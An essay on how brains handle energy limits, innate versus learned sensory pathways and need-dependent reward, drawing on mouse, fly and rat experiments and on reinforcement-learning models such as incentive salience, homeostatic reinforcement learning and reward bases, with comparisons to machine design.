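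### Blurred vision in hungry mice

Food scarcity affects perception as well as memory. For *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15 per cent less than they otherwise would have. They recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The currents that excite its neurons had shrunk, which reduced the energy the neurons used on those currents by 29 per cent. The neurons still fired as often as before, because their resting voltage had moved closer to the level at which they fire.

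That made them less reliable, because small random fluctuations could now set off a signal. A neuron that normally responded to lines at one angle also responded to lines at others, and the range of angles widened by 32 per cent. In a water maze, the mice had to swim towards one striped pattern and ignore another. The underfed mice did as well as the others when the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees there was no clear difference between the groups.

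All the mice had eaten their fill before the recordings, so they were not hungry. The loss of precision depended on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. Ten days of extra leptin restored the neurons' precision even though the mice were still on restricted food. Their perception therefore depended on the state of the body but had little to do with what they wanted at that moment. The cortex saved energy by encoding less detail, including detail that might have helped the mice find food. Padamsey and colleagues did not test images of food, and they note that hunger may sharpen the response to those.

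A later experiment suggests that vision does not require this blurring. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated the work with female mice that had lost the same share of their weight. Leptin fell by 72 per cent in males and 28 per cent in females, while the neurons' preference for particular angles fell by 27 per cent in males and 13 per cent in females. Neither fall in females was statistically significant, though the experiment could not rule out a smaller effect. But a mouse can evidently keep its vision largely intact through a food shortage if it saves energy elsewhere. The blurring in males is best understood as a way of saving energy, and some mice seem able to do without it.

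Animals can also save energy by learning. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, measured how much glucose neurons used while mice performed tasks that depend on the hippocampus and the cortex. The neurons used significantly less glucose per performance after the mice had learned the task than before. Later savings can therefore offset some of the energy used to form a new memory, if the animal survives long enough to use it. An animal close to starvation may have to forgo these savings.

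### Do machines have a similar reason?

Computers also have limited energy, memory and communication, so the same pressures can apply to them. Some machines already tie learning to resources. In 2017 Google described a phone keyboard that learned from its user's typing on the phone itself, but only while the phone was idle, plugged in and connected to free wireless internet. Like the fly, the phone put off learning that used a lot of resources until it had enough of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their model might help engineers whose learning systems have to work within tight limits. A robot that learns in the field on one battery would be an obvious example.

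The argument mostly fails for a model trained in a data centre. Training is very expensive, but the company that owns the machine pays for it and decides when it stops. The model has no energy reserve of its own to run down, so learning something that takes a lot of energy today doesn't make it less likely to work tomorrow. The condition that made Jiang's flies switch between memories is therefore missing.

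Limited memory is a more general problem. An agent might use its needs to decide what to remember, but its current need is a poor guide. A hungry animal that finds a stream should remember it, since it will be thirsty later. An engineered agent would do better to store what is likely to be useful across all its future needs, which requires knowing what needs it can have but not feeling any of them at the time.

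Machines also have some reason to use broadcast signals, because sending one number to a million processors takes less communication than sending each its own instructions. Engineers who train a model over a slow network do compress what they send. On a single modern chip there is less need to limit communication, and the usual training methods compute a separate correction for every connection in the model. A machine that does broadcast a signal can use it to report how well things went without also reporting how much battery charge is left.

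Animals don't have that freedom. For a fly, sugar is both the fuel for learning and what it seeks when hungry, so any gauge of one is also a gauge of the other. A designer can separate fuel from reward. A robot that sorts parcels may need to check its battery before learning for an hour, while its reward depends only on the parcels. If the battery ran too low for sorting, the robot would need to find a socket, and the battery level would then affect its choices too. Even then, it could use an ordinary reading of the battery level for both purposes, and it would have no reason to see the parcels less clearly.

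## Why the brain processes each sense twice

A genome has to contain its instructions before the animal has learned anything. Byrnes uses this limit to defend the brain's double processing of vision, one of its most frequently cited kludges. Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a small structure in the midbrain. In frogs, the equivalent region guides the tongue to insects in mid-air. Begley, in *In our messy reptilian brains*, an article about Linden's book *The Accidental Mind*, adds that the superior colliculus helps people duck a stray baseball, although the human cortex now processes most signals from the eyes.

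Linden considers the midbrain system a leftover. He points out in the short film *David Linden* that the brain also has two systems for hearing, and that it then has to combine the two streams to produce behaviour. He says no engineer would have designed it like this. Byrnes replies in *Two subsystems* that if he were building an artificial general intelligence, he would certainly give it two systems for processing the senses.

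His argument starts with reactions that an animal cannot safely learn by trial and error. A mouse that had to learn from experience that hawks are dangerous might not survive its first encounter with one. So the mouse needs an inborn reaction, which requires a detector for something like an expanding dark shape overhead, a circuit for running away, and a connection between them. The genome has to specify where that connection begins and ends.

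The visual cortex is a poor place for the connection to begin. If it learns from scratch, as Byrnes holds, some of its cells may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but these cells will differ from mouse to mouse. Suppose that any one of 1,000 cells is equally likely to become the one that responds. A genome that connected one particular cell to the running circuit would pick the correct cell in one mouse out of 1,000. If it connected all of them, the mouse would run from everything it saw. The reaction therefore needs a detector outside the cortex, with wiring that is much the same in every mouse.

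An inborn detector cannot replace the cortex either, because many useful patterns, such as the smell of a particular tree, are too specific for animals to have evolved detectors for them. Byrnes finds the same division in other senses. Taste signals, for example, go to an area of the cortex and to a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem.

### Looming shadows

Mice do have such a reaction, and it is quite selective. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. A black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the visual field in a quarter of a second, and this repeated 15 times. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, three of them within a quarter of a second of the disc's first appearance. The others froze.

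No mouse fled within a second from a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc, or a disc that darkened without growing, and none fled at all from a growing black disc beneath the floor. A detector this crude could plausibly develop from genetic instructions, and part of it is in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identified a type of cell in the mouse retina that responds strongly to looming shapes but not to related kinds of motion.

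The next stage is the colliculus. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, used light to silence a group of its cells while a disc loomed over mice. This blocked freezing, which returned when the light was off. When the researchers instead activated these cells, mice froze for 20 to 150 seconds with nothing overhead. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to separate pathways out of the colliculus. Evans (2018) found that, for escape, the colliculus has only a weak and unreliable connection to the next region. This connection acts as a threshold, so the mouse runs only if activity in the colliculus is strong.

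The visual cortex contributes little to a mouse's basic reaction to a looming disc. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, silenced several higher visual areas in mice that had never seen such a disc, and this did not change how often the mice fled. The same seems to hold for another inborn fear. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, mice without a primary visual cortex were still afraid of heights, though they were worse than other mice at recognising a place where they had received shocks. These experiments show that mice do not need the visual cortex for such reactions, but not whether a genome could have built the reactions through it.

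### From the taste of cake to the thought of it

Byrnes's argument raises the opposite problem of how inborn drives come to act on concepts that the genome could not have specified. The steering subsystem can detect sugar on the tongue, but it cannot recognise a birthday cake in a shop window. Yet people want cake that they are only thinking about, and they feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire.

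Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. According to an essay in Asterisk, each predictor would receive input from many cells in the learning subsystem and learn to predict one hard-wired signal, such as the signal for a sweet taste. It would give more weight to inputs that improve its predictions and less to the rest. The genome would only have to specify the signal and the learning rule, because the predictor would learn which cells are useful.

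A standard learning rule from machine learning can illustrate the idea. The predictor adds up its inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, and adjusts the weights after each experience:

$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - p)\,x_i$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $t$ is the hard-wired signal that follows, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. For example, a child sometimes eats cake in the kitchen and sometimes sits there with nothing to eat. One input is active when the child thinks of cake, and another when they are in the kitchen. Both weights start at 0, a sweet taste counts as 1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The first slice of cake is a complete surprise, so both weights rise to 0.5. The next time, there is no cake, so the kitchen's weight falls to 0.25. After three visits of each kind, the weight for cake is about 0.72 and the weight for the kitchen about 0.14. With more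 visits, they approach 1 and 0.

The thought of cake now produces a prediction of sweetness. The child learned what triggers this prediction, but the brainstem can use it because it arrives along a connection that the genome specified. If the child is hungry, the brainstem can respond with saliva and with a signal that favours the thought of fetching some cake. Byrnes also thinks that hard-wired circuits sometimes use a prediction in place of the taste. The prediction at the table can then train an earlier one at the bakery door, much as a smell of baking changed the newcomer's expectations in the breakfast example.

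Simple inborn signals can also help an animal form the concepts. The Asterisk essay cites a 2012 computer model of infant learning by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which starts with a detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector provides labelled examples of hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so once the model can recognise hands, it can use them to learn which way a face is looking.

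Songbirds offer evidence that inborn rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memory, and these responses fade when the bird sings to a mate. No genome could contain the particular song, so these neurons must have access to something the bird has learned, but this doesn't show that they get it from the kind of predictor Byrnes describes. He expects the human brain to contain hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum. The essay favours his theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

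### The fly's two smell pathways

Fruit flies provide a better test, because researchers can compare the same small circuits in many individuals. Odour signals in the fly go both to the mushroom body, its learning centre, and to the lateral horn, which handles inborn reactions. If Byrnes is right, the lateral horn should respond in much the same way in every fly, while the mushroom body's responses can vary.

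*Functional and anatomical specificity in a higher olfactory centre* estimates that the fly's lateral horn has about 1,400 neurons of more than 165 types. Researchers could genetically label some of these types, and those responded to the same odours from one fly to the next. But in the mushroom body, the pattern of cells that represents an odour differs between flies. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* reports that flies can learn to use even arbitrary patterns of input as cues. According to the review *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, destroying the mushroom body with chemicals abolishes learned aversion to an odour but leaves inborn aversion intact.

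The mushroom body also resembles the predictors in Byrnes's theory. Its output is divided into compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons, which carry inborn signals such as sweet taste or electric shock. These neurons change the strength of the connections between cells that represent odours and cells that influence behaviour. The fly has about 20 kinds of these dopamine neurons, so it has many hard-wired teaching signals rather than a single reward signal. This is much better evidence for learned predictors than anything yet available in mammals. The mushroom body may not count as a separate case, though, given the possible shared ancestry.

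The two pathways rejoin further on. *Neurogenetic dissection of the Drosophila lateral horn reveals major outputs* found that about 30 per cent of the lateral horn's projections converge with outputs of the mushroom body. *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers* (Dolan, Belliart-Guérin and colleagues, 2018) showed that flies need signals from the mushroom body to the lateral horn to retrieve a memory. Linden complains that a brain with two systems has to combine them. In the fly, combining them may save work, because the fly can avoid learned dangers using circuits that already steer it away from innate ones.

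### How empty is the cortex, and how separate are the routes?

The cortex starts with some built-in structure. Signals from the upper part of the visual field arrive at a predictable place in the cortex, and cortical areas send fibres to predictable targets. The cortex can also contribute to an apparently inborn reaction. Mice stop moving when a light flashes, and the review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes an experiment in which silencing output cells of the primary visual cortex weakened this response.

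But a flash is a special case, because the colliculus can react to it by detecting that many cortical cells have become active at once, no matter which ones. A looming shape is harder, because a particular pattern has to trigger the reaction. Byrnes's argument therefore requires only that the cells for that pattern end up in different places in different animals, not that the cortex be empty. If some cortical detector developed in the same place in every mouse, the genome could use it, and the argument for a second system would fail for that reaction.

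The amygdala is harder to classify. Byrnes assigns it to the learning subsystem, which starts out untrained. Yet Wei and colleagues found that signals travel from the colliculus through the thalamus to the amygdala in about 13 milliseconds, and that damage to the amygdala blocked the mice's defensive responses to looming discs. An untrained region seems unlikely to be essential to an inborn reaction, so part of the amygdala may have useful wiring from the start. If so, the boundary between Byrnes's two subsystems runs through the amygdala, though inborn reactions would still need detectors in predictable places.

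Inborn reactions also depend on experience. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura, 2022) reports that 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days, whose eyes had opened only a few days earlier, never escaped to the shelter from a looming disc. At 28 days, mice escaped in about two thirds of trials. Mice that spent the fourth week of life in darkness escaped in 22 per cent of trials, compared with 54 per cent for mice kept in similar boxes with normal lighting. The dark-reared mice froze more often instead, which suggests that they still detected the threat. The genome seems to provide the detector, and experience helps determine how the mouse responds.

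The cortex can change deeper circuits so that an animal stops fleeing from something harmless. Mederos and colleagues blocked the way to the shelter and showed mice discs of increasing contrast, none of which did any harm. After the researchers removed the barrier, these mice rarely fled from the discs. When the researchers silenced the higher visual areas during training, the mice still fled afterwards. Silencing the same areas after training did not bring the fleeing back. By then, the learned behaviour depended on changes in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a region below the cortex that can suppress activity in the colliculus. Silencing this region made the trained mice flee again.

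So the two routes interact closely, and learning happens outside the cortex too. They still have different roles in these experiments. The inborn route lets the mouse react to looming shapes before it has any experience of them, and the cortex uses experience to correct that reaction.

Faces fit the theory less well. Byrnes thinks that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, and the review *Fast Detector/First Responder* reports that babies turn towards face-like images immediately after birth, when the cortex is still immature. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) found that cells in the colliculus of macaques favour faces within 50 milliseconds, while face-selective areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100. But when the researchers silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual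 cortex, the cells in the colliculus almost stopped responding to any images.

In adult monkeys, the midbrain's fast response to faces appears to depend on the cortex. Yu and colleagues built a model of the primary visual cortex from simple edge filters, and a classifier trained on its output distinguished faces from other objects with about 80 per cent accuracy. This shows that early visual signals contain enough information to detect faces. The model doesn't explain how the colliculus comes to weight each signal correctly, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures. Newborns may rely on an inborn detector that cortical signals later take over, but an experiment on adults can't establish that.

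These monkeys also complicate the usual explanation of blindsight, which Linden treats as evidence for his view. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing, yet many of them can grasp an object at the first attempt and judge facial expressions, especially anger, better than chance. Begley attributes this to the old midbrain system, and Scientific American's *When Blindness Is in the Mind, Not the Eyes* gives the same explanation for GY, a patient who lost all of his primary visual cortex on one side. If the human colliculus needs the cortex as much as the macaque's does, it is unclear how it could guide these people. Other pathways may have grown stronger after the damage, or signals may reach the remaining visual areas by a different route.

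Blindsight fits both Linden's explanation and Byrnes's. Linden expects some visual ability to survive damage to the cortex because the older system never disappeared, and Byrnes expects it because that system has a job of its own. The fly's smell pathways are more informative because their wiring differs in the particular way that Byrnes's explanation predicts.

### What an engineer could do instead

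The genome has to specify a connection before learning begins. An engineer can train a network first, find the units that respond to looming shapes, and then connect those units to a robot's brakes. She can also copy the trained network into every robot she builds later, so each one starts with a learned detector in a known place, whereas a young mouse cannot inherit what its mother's cortex has learned.

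Such a robot could do without a second visual system, but one might still be worth having. A simple detector can react sooner than a large network, and further learning cannot disturb it if its wiring is fixed. In a network that keeps learning, the units that detect looming shapes may come to respond to something else, and the engineer would then have to find the right units again. These are good reasons for a separate collision sensor, but they are weaker than the mouse's reason, because the engineer has other ways to make the connection.

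Connecting rewards to learned concepts is harder to avoid. The Asterisk essay argues that any brain-like general intelligence would need at least a simple steering subsystem, plus something like Thought Assessors to make use of learned concepts. Some agents, such as a chess program, can do without the assessors because they can take their reward directly from the rules of a game. But suppose a household robot has to keep its elderly owner comfortable. No sensor measures comfort, so the designer has to connect the reward to something a machine has learned to recognise.

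She could look inside the robot's network for units that represent comfort. She could also ask people to mark the moments in recordings when somebody looks comfortable, then train a predictor on their labels. This is Byrnes's learned predictor with human judgements in place of the taste of sugar. A third method is to have another trained model score the robot's behaviour. That model needs no access to the robot's internal units, because it can work from the same images or a written description. The scene then goes through two systems again, one that acts and one that evaluates, but both are learned.

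The function is therefore necessary for any agent whose reward depends on things it has to learn to recognise, while the brain's way of performing it is replaceable. None of the engineer's methods guarantees that the reward is connected to the right concept, however. A child who has only ever seen real cakes will expect a wax one to taste sweet. Labels leave the same kind of gap. Suppose that five yes-or-no features describe every situation the robot can meet, which makes 32 possible situations, and that people have labelled 20 of them. The other 12 can each count as comfortable or not, so

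$$2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

different rules agree with every label. A network that has learned from a great deal of human language will probably favour a sensible rule over most of these, but the labels alone do not require it to.

If everyone who looked comfortable in the recordings was also smiling, for example, the labels fit "smiling" as well as "comfortable". A robot trained on them might tell jokes to an owner in pain to make him smile. The engineer can check for this by showing the network a comfortable person with a blank expression, which a genome can't do with a cortex. But she has to think of the difference between smiling and comfort before she can test for it.

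## How bodily needs change what learned cues are worth

Animals can adjust what a learned cue is worth even the first time they feel a need. The best evidence comes from experiments with rats and salt. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but a rat whose body is short of sodium drinks it eagerly. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so experimenters can decide when a rat first feels the need.

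In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever appeared, with its own sound, just before a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

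After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. They then presented the levers again, without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it reappeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only found the strong salt solution disgusting before. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Five days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal. The rats' last taste of the solution had been pleasant, so a bad experience cannot explain this decline.

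Neurons can change their responses just as quickly. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain that receives signals from the striatum. In normal rats, its neurons fired strongly in response to a tone that signalled sugar but not to one that signalled strong salt. In salt-deficient rats, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt while deficient.

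Dopamine neurons reverse their response to the taste of salt itself when the body is short of sodium. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from these neurons in six rats while a tone announced a drink, which was sugar water three times out of four and salt water otherwise. Salt normally pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level. When the rats were short of sodium, salt produced large peaks, higher than those for sugar. Because the same tone came before both drinks, this experiment doesn't show how need affects a cue for salt.

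The evidence on cues is less consistent. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which rats learned about a salt cue while their sodium was normal. When these rats later became salt-deficient, their dopamine rose at the taste of salt but not at the cue. This is hard to reconcile with the rats that rush to a lever. But dopamine may not cause the change in behavior. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most closely tied to reward, salt-deficient rats kept their appetite for salt. The researchers concluded that dopamine neurons detect the change but that it begins elsewhere.

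### Why a stored value is not enough

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning stores one number for each cue and corrects it with reward prediction errors. Suppose training has given the salt lever a value of −4. The rats received no salt between the injection and the test, so nothing could have corrected that value, and the lever should still have repelled them. Even if they had seen the lever many times without the squirt of salt, its value would have risen towards 0 but never above it.

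A single number also leaves out what the lever predicts. Another lever that signals a bitter taste could also have a value of −4. A sodium shortage should make only the salt lever attractive, but the two stored values are identical. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) therefore argue that the rats must have learned to expect a salty taste, not just something bad. This need not involve elaborate planning. They cite an older experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned cues when they became short of salt.

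Ordinary hunger gives weaker evidence. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released by a food cue, without any further pairing of cue and food. But laboratory rats have been full many times and could have learned what food is worth in that state. Byrnes points out in *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* that the same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to salt, because the rats might sometimes have been slightly short of sodium and eaten something slightly salty. He thinks this explanation is less likely than an inborn response but does not rule it out.

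### Incentive salience

Zhang and colleagues describe the change with an equation for incentive salience, the power of a cue to attract an animal or, when it is negative, to repel it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes this pull from pleasure, since addicts can be drawn to a drug out of all proportion to how much they enjoy it. The equation is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

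Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, when the cue appears, and $\tilde V(s_t)$ is the cue's incentive salience. The cue's learned reward is $r_t$, and $\kappa$ (kappa) is a positive number that represents the body's current state. The function $\tilde r$ adjusts the reward to that state. $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount, as before. If the body is in the same state as during training, $\kappa$ is 1 and the cue has its ordinary learned value. Appetite raises $\kappa$ above 1, and satiety lowers it.

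The adjustment takes one of two forms:

$$\tilde r = \kappa r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$$

Multiplying a learned reward by $\kappa$ works for a food that becomes more or less attractive, but a positive $\kappa$ cannot turn disgust into desire. If salt has a learned reward of −1 and $\kappa$ rises to 5, the product is −5, and the lever becomes more repulsive. Adding $\ln \kappa$ instead gives −1 + 1.61 = 0.61, and the lever becomes attractive. A negative multiplier would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference too. Of three solutions worth −1, −2 and −3, the most disgusting would become the most desirable, whereas adding the same amount to all three keeps them in order.

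Each appetite has its own $\kappa$, which acts on the cues for its own rewards. The equation therefore works only if the brain already knows which cues predict salt, and a stored value doesn't include that information. Dayan and Berridge accept this criticism, although Berridge helped to write the equation. They say the equation reproduces the change in the rats' behaviour without explaining how the brain calculates it.

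It does make the useful prediction that $\kappa$ should affect the last cue before a reward more than an earlier one, because $\kappa$ adjusts only the reward directly at hand. If one cue leads to a second, which leads to sugar worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\kappa$ is 3, then the first cue has an incentive salience of 0.9 and the second has 3. Zhang and colleagues tested this with amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system, in place of a bodily need. As predicted, the drug mainly strengthened the response of ventral pallidum neurons to the second cue.

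### When rats fail to adjust

Needs also have less influence on actions whose payoff comes later. In an experiment that Byrnes contrasts with the salt levers, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had previously had both sugar water and pellets while thirsty, pressed the lever much more. Apparently, rats have to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then.

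In a related experiment, the same animals showed both results. Very hungry rats learned to press a lever that let them reach food behind a flap. When they were full, they kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got near the stalls.

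Byrnes explains these cases with his theory's learned predictors. When salt seems only seconds away, a predictor of salty taste sends a signal to the brainstem, which has an inborn rule that salt is good when the body is short of sodium. For more distant outcomes, the brain relies mainly on a general prediction of value, which it has to learn from experience. In a January 2026 update, he called this an oversimplification, since just the idea of watermelon can make a person feel sick after a bad enough experience with it. Dayan and Berridge discuss another explanation, in which the rat can work out the new value but is unsure of it, so it follows its old habits until it has tasted the food again.

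On either account, the thirsty rat knows that the lever brings sugar water, and its brain can respond to thirst, but it doesn't combine the two in time to choose the right action. This limitation may save some wiring or may simply be clumsy design, and an engineer would have no reason to copy it.

### Reward as a return to balance

The equation for incentive salience does not explain why a shortage of sodium should make salt attractive in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive this from homeostasis, the regulation of internal quantities such as salt and temperature around their set points. They use "drive" for a single number, $D$, that measures how far the body is from all its set points:

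$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

$H_t$ stands for the whole internal state at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ for the level of one quantity, and $h_i^*$ for its set point. The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from balance. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive,

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

where $K_t$ is the change that the outcome makes to the body.

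In a simple example, an animal has a single need with a set point of 5, and its drive is the squared distance from that point ($n = 2$ and $m = 1$). Each unit of food raises its level by 1. At level 1, a unit of food reduces drive from 16 to 9, so it is worth 7. At level 4, it reduces drive from 1 to 0 and is worth 1. At level 5, it raises drive from 0 to 1 and is worth −1, so the formula needs no separate rule for disgust. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the approach to salt, using a learning agent whose reward depends on both the taste and the body's need for sodium.

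Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that seeks this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can, provided that it discounts the future. The reason is easiest to see if time passes in steps. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D_0$, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives small, and the sooner it does so the better. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), this incentive disappears. An agent that lets its level fall from 4 to 1 loses 15 but regains it on climbing back to 4, so a spell of near-starvation makes no difference to its total. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable. That holds for their definition of reward. A designer could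 instead penalise an agent at every step for its current drive, which would give it a reason to avoid starvation even without discounting.

The theory also covers needs that a cue predicts. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but when a signal came before each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

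### Designs for a need the agent has never met

The drive formula gives the value of salt once it reaches the body. But the rats valued the lever correctly before they had tasted salt in their new state. An agent with the right reward function might still fail to do this.

An engineer could feed the agent's needs into its value estimate, along with everything else it observes. The agent then learns what a cue is worth at each level of hunger or thirst. This should work well for needs that vary during training. But suppose the input for sodium deficiency has always been 0. In the learning rule from the cake example, the change in each weight is proportional to its input, so this weight keeps its initial value. When the need arises, its effect on the agent's values will be arbitrary. An agent with many needs might learn the general pattern that whatever it lacks is good, though nothing guarantees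 this.

Van Swieten and Bogacz avoid this problem by specifying in advance how need affects the estimate. In their model, an outcome's value is roughly the motivation for it times the amount received. The motivation is the set point minus the current level, so it is positive in a shortage and negative in an excess. If the agent has learned how much salt a lever brings, the lever's value changes sign as soon as the motivation does.

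Their model has its own drawback, because motivation also affects how fast the agent learns. The correction after each experience is proportional to the square of the motivation. They set motivation at 0.2 for a rat near balance and 2 for a deficient one, so for the same error in the expected amount, the first correction is a hundred times smaller in the rat near balance. This matches the rats in Cone's experiment, which seemed to have learned almost nothing about the salt cue while their sodium was normal. It fits Robinson and Berridge's rats only if the rats' disgust at the strong solution counts as a powerful motivation to avoid it.

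An agent can also recompute values from a world model. It predicts that the lever brings salt and that salt raises its sodium by one unit, then works out how this would change its drive. With the drive formula from the food example, an agent that has spent its whole life at level 5 can calculate that the lever, always worth −1 before, is worth 7 at level 1. But this works only because the agent was given the formula. If it has to learn from experience how good each outcome is, its world model contains only unpleasant memories of salt. In Dayan and Berridge's image, the tree of possible futures has no leaf for pleasant saltiness. The agent can predict that salt is coming, but without a rule given in advance, it can't work out that salt is now good.

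The third design stores predicted outcomes apart from their current worth. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give the agent a separate value for each type of reward, each with its own prediction error, and combine them only when the agent has to choose:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

$V_i(x)$ is the amount of reward type $i$ that the agent expects after situation $x$, with later amounts discounted, and $m_i$ is a weight set by its current need for that type. Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and no sugar. If the weight for salt is −1, the lever is worth −1. When sodium runs low and the weight rises to 4, the lever is immediately worth 4, without any relearning. In simulations, this model reproduced the rats' sudden change of behaviour, while an agent with a single stored value kept avoiding the lever.

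The method also takes less memory than the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit every place from every other place. Millidge and colleagues compared the two in a room of 36 squares with three types of reward, where the successor representation needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers and the separate values need 36 × 3 = 108. The two agents performed about equally well when the desired object changed. But an agent with separate values can handle a need it has never felt only if its designer anticipated that need. The model of the rats, for example, has to assume that they keep a built-in record of salt. If a warehouse robot has kept track of charge and heat but not of dust, its records won't help when dust starts to clog its motors. A successor representation could still help, provided that it distinguished the dusty places from the others.

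Storing averages loses information too. At level 4 in the food example, one unit of food is worth 1, but two units take the animal past its set point to level 6 and are worth nothing. A lever that always gives one unit is therefore better than one that gives two units half the time and none otherwise. The weighted sum assigns both levers the same value because they give the same amount of food on average. An animal can distinguish them by using a world model that predicts each possible outcome.

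Some evidence suggests that brains keep separate predictions for different rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that had learned cues for juice and banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as its value. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two predictions, and the team's simulations suggest that the method can work with such mixtures. Data from one monkey are limited support for a theory, but the compartments of the fruit fly's mushroom body fit the design closely.

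However, animals' needs also affect what they learn. Fish were more likely to choose a stimulus they had first met while hungry over an equally palatable alternative. Millidge and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited resources would do best to learn about every outcome, whatever it needs at the time. Learning mainly about what it currently lacks may save an animal energy, as the fly's choice between kinds of memory does, but a well-fed animal may then fail to notice where food is.

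A motivated agent's needs have to affect its choices, as in the example of the fork with food and water, but the salt experiments don't support mixing needs in before the agent chooses. The designs that cope with an unfamiliar need keep a record of what will happen that the need has not altered, and apply the need when the agent makes the choice. The brain brings needs in through taste and the brainstem, but other routes could do the same job.

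### Does the agent need a body that can be harmed?

In all these designs, a need is a number that the agent tries to keep near a target. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio went further in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They proposed robots that would have to keep their own soft, easily damaged, sensor-filled bodies intact. They argued that such a machine would have goals of its own, might develop something like feelings, and would cope better with varied surroundings.

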